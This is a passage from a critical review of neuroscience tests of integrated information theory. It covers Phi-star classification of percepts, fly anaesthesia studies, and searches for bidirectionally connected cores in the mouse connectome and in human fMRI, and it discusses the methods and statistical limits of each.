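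Haun and colleagues also offer a less ambitious explanation for the advantage of Φ*. Mutual information leaves out the part of a signal that does not persist over time, and Φ* also leaves out what stays within a single part of the system. Each step may remove noise and so make the categories easier to separate. The researchers found that entropy and mutual information from single channels matched the percepts very poorly, which supports a role for interactions. But they did not compare Φ* with other measures of interaction between channels, so the result does not distinguish integration in IIT's sense from other kinds of interaction.

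Even a perfect correlation would not establish IIT's central claim, that an experience is identical to a structure of integrated information. The classification tested little of that structure because it treated each pattern as a list of 11 numbers, and the authors conceded to the reviewers that this loses some of the meaning. Reordering the numbers in the same way for every trial would not change the scores, so the classification cannot show that the hierarchy of groups mirrors the parts of an experience. In most of the comparisons, the patterns also had to separate only two categories, such as seen and unseen faces, and many features of brain activity could do that without sharing the structure of the experience.

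### Later work on information structures

The closest follow-up used fruit flies and concerned the level of consciousness, not its content. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* (2021), Leung, Cohen and colleagues recorded from 15 channels in the brains of 13 flies, awake and under isoflurane. They reduced each signal to on or off, then applied the formulas of IIT 3.0 to all 1,365 sets of four channels. Each set gave a pattern of 15 values, one for each combination of its channels, because IIT 3.0 counts single channels too.

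The values fell under anaesthesia throughout the brain. Within a given fly, the whole pattern distinguished waking from anaesthesia about 9 percentage points more accurately than the single number Φ. When the researchers tested the method on a fly they had not used for training, the pattern and Φ were about equally accurate. The result supports the use of patterns, but it is not a replication of the human study. Leung and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that had examined information structures in neural data, which was Haun's.

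### Varied responses to meaningful images

Before the ECoG study appeared, Oizumi took part in an fMRI experiment on a simpler property, how much brain activity varies as the content of experience changes. Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, showed six people four minutes of Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*, the same film in four-second pieces in random order, and "TV noise" made by scrambling the pixels of each frame. They showed each version 30 times and measured how hard the brain activity was to compress. On a scale where each person's highest value is 1, this differentiation averaged 1.00 for the film, 0.82 for the reordered film and 0.59 for the noise. The images themselves had the opposite order, with the noise hardest to compress, so the brain responses followed the variety of what people experienced rather than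 the variety of the images. *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness* later reported that meaningful pictures also produced more varied responses than less meaningful ones in scalp recordings.

Brain activity can be differentiated without being integrated. If every region varied independently, the activity would be very hard to compress, yet separating the regions would lose no information. Boly and colleagues therefore also estimated Φ* and found the same order, but on average Φ* was only about 2% lower for the reordered film than for the original and 4% lower for the noise. For each set of 80 regions, they tried only 1,000 of the more than 10²² ways to split it in half, and they called the resulting values "extremely undersampled approximations". They also averaged the activity over the 30 showings, which leaves mainly the responses that the film evoked. Some of the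 rise in Φ* may therefore come from regions responding to the same scenes rather than influencing one another.

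## Bidirectionally connected cores in the mouse connectome and in human fMRI

IIT's third prediction is that consciousness should arise in the strongest complex. Haun and his co-authors could not tell whether their electrodes lay inside that complex, because searching for it would have taken millions of years. Oizumi and his colleagues have since made the search fast enough for whole brains by replacing integrated information with simpler quantities. They have run it on a mouse connectome, a map of the connections between brain regions, and on fMRI scans of 352 people.

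### How to find a core

*Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome* (Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi, 2022) explains the method with a network of ten nodes, A to J. Nodes C, D, G and H send connections into the middle of the network and get none back, like the nerves that run from the retina. Node A only receives connections, like a motor nerve. The other five, B, E, F, I and J, have connections in both directions.

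The method starts with a measure of how strongly two halves of a network, L and R, influence each other. If w(L→R) is the total weight of the connections from L to R, the bidirectional connection strength is

w(L; R) = min( w(L→R), w(R→L) ).

A weight of 3 one way and 1 the other gives a strength of 1, while a weight of 2 each way gives a strength of 2. Averaging the two directions would give 2 in both cases. If all connections run one way, the strength is zero.

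A network's minimum cut is the division with the lowest bidirectional strength, and that strength is the network's score. The minimum cut corresponds to the minimum information partition in IIT. The whole ten-node network scores 0, because cutting off node A breaks connections in one direction only. The group {B, E, F, I, J} scores 1, because only one connection runs each way between B and the other four nodes. The group {E, F, I, J} scores 2.

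Both groups are complexes because each is harder to divide than any larger group that contains it, and one lies inside the other. A node's coreness is the score of the strongest complex that contains it. E, F, I and J have a coreness of 2, B has a coreness of 1, and the five one-way nodes have a coreness of 0. If one ignores the direction of the connections, C, D, G and H join the strongest core.

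A brute-force search of a network of N nodes tests every group of two or more nodes, 2ᴺ − N − 1 in all. Hierarchical partitioning tests only N − 1 groups. It splits the network at its minimum cut, then splits each part the same way until only single nodes remain. For seven nodes, this takes 6 tests instead of 120. (Kitazono and his co-authors print 57, which is the count for six nodes.) For the 426 regions of the mouse connectome, it takes 425 tests instead of about 10¹²⁸.

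The shortcut finds every complex. If a group of nodes has members on both sides of a network's minimum cut, the cut also splits the group, and the connections it breaks inside the group can be no stronger than those it breaks in the whole network. The group is therefore no harder to divide than the whole network, so it cannot be a complex. Every complex smaller than the network must lie entirely on one side of the cut, and the same argument applies to each side.

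This proof depends on monotonicity, which means that adding nodes to either side never weakens the connection between the sides. Bidirectional strength and the mutual information between two halves are both monotonic. Φ is not, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find complexes as IIT defines them.

*Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2020) introduced the algorithm and tried it on monkey ECoG, using mutual information. An earlier paper, *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017), had used 64 signals from an awake monkey to test a fast search for the best cut. The new algorithm also searched the subsystems and found complexes that were characteristic of the recordings and stable over time. These two properties make the complexes unlikely to be products of noise, but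 do not connect them with consciousness.

### How a graph core differs from a complex in IIT

The connectome version is further from IIT than the ECoG version. A connectome is a fixed wiring diagram, whereas IIT describes how a system changes from one state to the next. In his grant report, KAKEN's *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Oizumi calls the result an "information core", which according to IIT corresponds to the location of consciousness. But the weight of an anatomical connection does not show how much information passes along it. A graph also describes only pairs of regions, so it leaves out any effect that depends on three or more regions together.

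Two parts of the method come from IIT. The definition of a complex is the one in IIT 2.0, except for the measure of strength. Taking the smaller of the strengths in the two directions follows IIT 3.0, in which one calculates information about the past and about the future and keeps the lower value.

The nesting of the cores fits less well with the later theory. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, make it an axiom that an experience has unique borders, so a region is either part of it or not, whereas coreness is a matter of degree. If the strongest core is the conscious complex, a region in the third-strongest core but not the strongest would be outside the complex under a strict reading of IIT, despite its high coreness.

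### The mouse connectome

Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi used a published connectome with 213 regions in each hemisphere. It covers the brainstem and cerebellum as well as the cortex, so they could test Tononi's argument about the cerebellum.

The three strongest complexes consist almost entirely of isocortex, the six-layered tissue that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The only other regions in them are the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, and the basolateral amygdala, which is important for emotion and for learning from reward and fear. Both are in the third complex. Regions of the thalamus, the main relay between the cortex and the rest of the brain, appear in the fourth to ninth complexes. The cerebellum, midbrain, pons and medulla all have low coreness.

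This network has five separate peaks. Four are weak pairs of regions, so the mouse brain is nearly a single large module at this scale.

The pattern largely disappears when one ignores the direction of connections. The second-strongest complex then includes regions from every major division of the brain except the cerebellar cortex. The caudoputamen, a deep structure involved in movement, and the frontal pole of the cortex then rank at the top, because the two have a strong connection in one direction and a weak one in the other. S-core decomposition, a standard method for finding network cores, gives almost the same result as ignoring direction. Many regions with high coreness have few or weak connections overall, so coreness does not simply identify hubs.

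Kitazono and colleagues conclude that two-way connection may characterise the regions essential to consciousness. The comparison with s-cores supports the narrower claim that direction matters to the result. The claim about consciousness has weaker support, because it depends on a list of essential regions taken from earlier literature, and they compared the cores with this list by inspection, without a statistical test. When they first make the comparison, they cite three papers, all co-authored by Tononi. They later cite work by supporters of other theories, and the evidence on the cerebellum, which comes from people with brain damage, does not depend on any theory.

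They also treat the mismatches leniently. The basolateral amygdala has the same coreness as the claustrum, but they know of little evidence linking the amygdala to consciousness and leave it for further research. They count the claustrum as a success partly because it helps control sleep and arousal. The brainstem is also needed for consciousness, yet they count its low coreness as a success too because, they argue, it only makes consciousness possible, as the heart does. By that standard, a role in arousal should not count in favour of the claustrum either.

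A region can also score low simply because it sends out or receives little, however the rest of the network is connected. One way to cut any group is to separate a single region from the others, so a region's coreness can never exceed the smaller of its total input and its total output.

The most serious limit is that the connectome describes anatomy, not activity. A mouse has essentially the same connectome when it is awake, in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, so the connectome cannot explain why consciousness comes and goes. Kitazono and colleagues accept this and propose looking for cores in brain activity. They expect these to resemble the anatomical cores, because activity travels along anatomical connections.

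### Cores in human brain activity

Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, looked for bidirectionally connected cores in data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. They used fMRI from 352 unrelated people aged 22 to 36, scanned at rest or during one of seven tasks, such as gambling, listening to language or moving parts of the body. They divided the brain into 200 cortical and 32 subcortical regions.

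Since fMRI does not show which region influences which, they estimated this with transfer entropy. The transfer entropy from region X to region Y is the amount by which X's past improves a prediction of Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past already provides:

T(X→Y) = H(Y next | Y past) − H(Y next | Y past, X past),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that Y's own past leaves 1 nat of uncertainty about its next value, and that adding X's past reduces this to 0.8. The transfer entropy is then 0.2 nats. The researchers divided each value by the information that the two pasts provide together, so that they could compare different pairs. They kept the strongest 10% of links and searched the network for complexes. Finally, they scaled coreness to a maximum of 1 in each of the eight conditions and took the average.

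Cortical regions had higher coreness than subcortical ones (F = 115.3), and this division accounted for a third of the variance in coreness between regions. The result also held when the researchers kept 5% or 20% of the links. But they pooled everyone's scans into one network for each condition, so the test compares 232 regions and does not show how much people differ. It also treats neighbouring regions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

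The direction of connections mattered much less in the human fMRI data than in the mouse connectome. When Taguchi and colleagues ignored direction, the difference between cortex and subcortex grew (F = 235.5) and accounted for half the variance. The human result therefore does not support the idea that two-way connections are what distinguish the cortex from the subcortex.

### Coreness and electrical stimulation

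Within the cortex, the researchers compared coreness with the effects of electrical stimulation. The data came from an earlier study of 67 people with epilepsy who had electrodes placed on or in the brain to monitor seizures. Experimenters passed a current through one site at a time and asked whether the patient noticed any change, such as a flash, a tingling, an emotion or a movement. The measure was the share of electrodes in each of 17 cortical networks that produced a change. The researchers reasoned that if a strong core supports perception, a disturbance anywhere in the core should spread through it and alter what the person experiences.

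Networks with higher average coreness responded more often, with a correlation of 0.462. With only 17 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.755, so the true correlation could be zero. Two smooth maps of the cortex can resemble each other by chance, so the researchers also tested the correlation against random maps as smooth as the real one, which gave a p-value of 0.086.

Ignoring direction reduced the correlation slightly, to 0.419, and simply summing each region's links gave 0.387. With 17 data points, differences this small are no evidence that two-way connection matters. Taguchi and colleagues call the correlation a "non-negligible and moderate effect" but acknowledge that it is not statistically robust.

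In the stimulation data, some patients may have reported a movement rather than a direct change in perception, because a current can make a muscle twitch. The proposed mechanism also implies that stimulating a region outside the core should affect perception if that region sends signals into the core, but stimulation outside the strong cores generally had little effect. The researchers suggest that a stronger current might have an effect.

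A firmer result is that coreness rose towards the sensory and motor end of a cortical gradient, which runs from areas for sensation and movement to areas for abstract thought and memory. The correlation was 0.397 across 200 regions (p = 0.0028). In the network with 20% of the links, it fell to 0.304, which is within the range of −0.304 to 0.335 that covered 95% of the random maps, although the reported p-value was 0.044.

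A comparison with thousands of published fMRI studies gave a similar result. Regions with high coreness were associated with topics such as eye movements, visual perception and action, while those with low coreness were associated with emotion and autobiographical memory. Working memory and cognitive control were also associated with high coreness, so the division was not clean. The result may partly explain the stimulation data, because a current in sensory or motor cortex tends to cause simple effects that patients can easily report.

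The absence of memory and emotion areas from the strong cores fits poorly with the idea that these cores mark the location of consciousness, because memories and emotions are conscious experiences too. Taguchi and colleagues suggest that sensory and motor areas interact in both directions all the time, while other areas do so only during certain tasks, so averaging over eight conditions hides their contribution. These other areas could also have weaker two-way links.

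### Why the thalamus appears only in the mouse

The two studies agree that strong cores are mainly cortical, but they disagree about structures below the cortex.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Anatomical connections | Transfer entropy between fMRI signals |
| Regions | 426, from the whole brain | 232, without the cerebellum or brainstem |
| Thalamus | Many regions with high coreness | Low coreness |
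| Amygdala | High coreness in the basolateral nucleus | Low coreness |
| Effect of ignoring direction | Cores spread across most of the brain | Difference between cortex and subcortex grows |

Taguchi and colleagues attribute the low human scores to weak estimated influences among subcortical regions and between those regions and the cortex. They leave open whether these estimates reflect the regions' true role, since some researchers hold that the thalamus or brainstem is necessary for consciousness. The species may differ, but the two studies also measured different things. A thalamic region can have thick connections to the cortex in both directions even if its fMRI signal doesn't improve predictions of cortical signals.

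That is especially likely because fMRI is slow. The scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds, and the researchers kept only fluctuations with periods of about 12 seconds to two minutes. Signals pass between the thalamus and cortex in milliseconds, so many exchanges would fit between two images. If blood flow also responds more slowly in one region than in another, the region that responds first can appear to drive the other. The researchers analysed regions two at a time, so a third region that influences both could also create a false link.

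In *Integrated information theory reveals the potential role of the posterior parietal cortex*, Phi, Ishii and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that such estimates of influence may not suit slow signals. They used mutual information instead for their own recordings from mice. Taguchi and colleagues recommend repeating the human study with faster methods, such as ECoG.

### Is this evidence for IIT?

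The Japanese funding agency JST (2022) lists the mouse study under a project to extend IIT. But Kitazono and colleagues write that many major theories predict strong two-way connections in the regions that support consciousness. They cite Stanislas Dehaene on global workspace theory and Victor Lamme, who holds that feedback between brain areas makes perception conscious. Oizumi Lab also justifies its search for a bidirectional core with experiments showing that consciousness needs feedback, an argument that does not depend on Φ.

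The method takes from IIT in particular the idea that a whole group must be hard to divide. This requirement helps exclude regions in the mouse, where every region has connections in both directions. A theory that required only some feedback would exclude none of them, not even the cerebellum. But a supporter of another theory could also require strong feedback. Neither study reports whether a simpler two-way measure, such as the smaller of each region's total input and output, would pick out the same regions without a search for the minimum cut.

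The definition of a core can change which brain regions are identified. Taguchi and colleagues built their networks in the same way as Gustavo Deco's group but defined a core differently. Deco's cores included the hippocampus and parts of the default mode network, such as the precuneus, which lie towards the abstract end of the gradient, whereas Taguchi and colleagues found sensory areas. Researchers need independent evidence of where consciousness arises to decide between the two definitions, and the stimulation data are too sparse to provide it.

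Taguchi and colleagues propose studying how the cores change in sleep, anaesthesia and coma, and whether other species have similar ones. Oizumi Lab's list of publications on the location of consciousness includes no later study of another mammal. New data in *Directed connectomes across species reveal conserved and divergent pathways of neural signaling* may make such a study possible. The paper combines brain scans of several species with connection directions from about 1,200 mouse experiments. But because the directions come from mice, these maps would be a poor test of whether two-way connection works the same way in other species.

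Other groups have used the search for complexes for different purposes. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) applies it with Φ_R, and Phi and colleagues used it to study how mice learn that a sound predicts a reward. Their results are a reason not to equate a core with the location of consciousness. The mice were awake and responding to sounds, but the primary auditory cortex was in the core in only 2 of 80 sessions, compared with 76 for the primary motor cortex.
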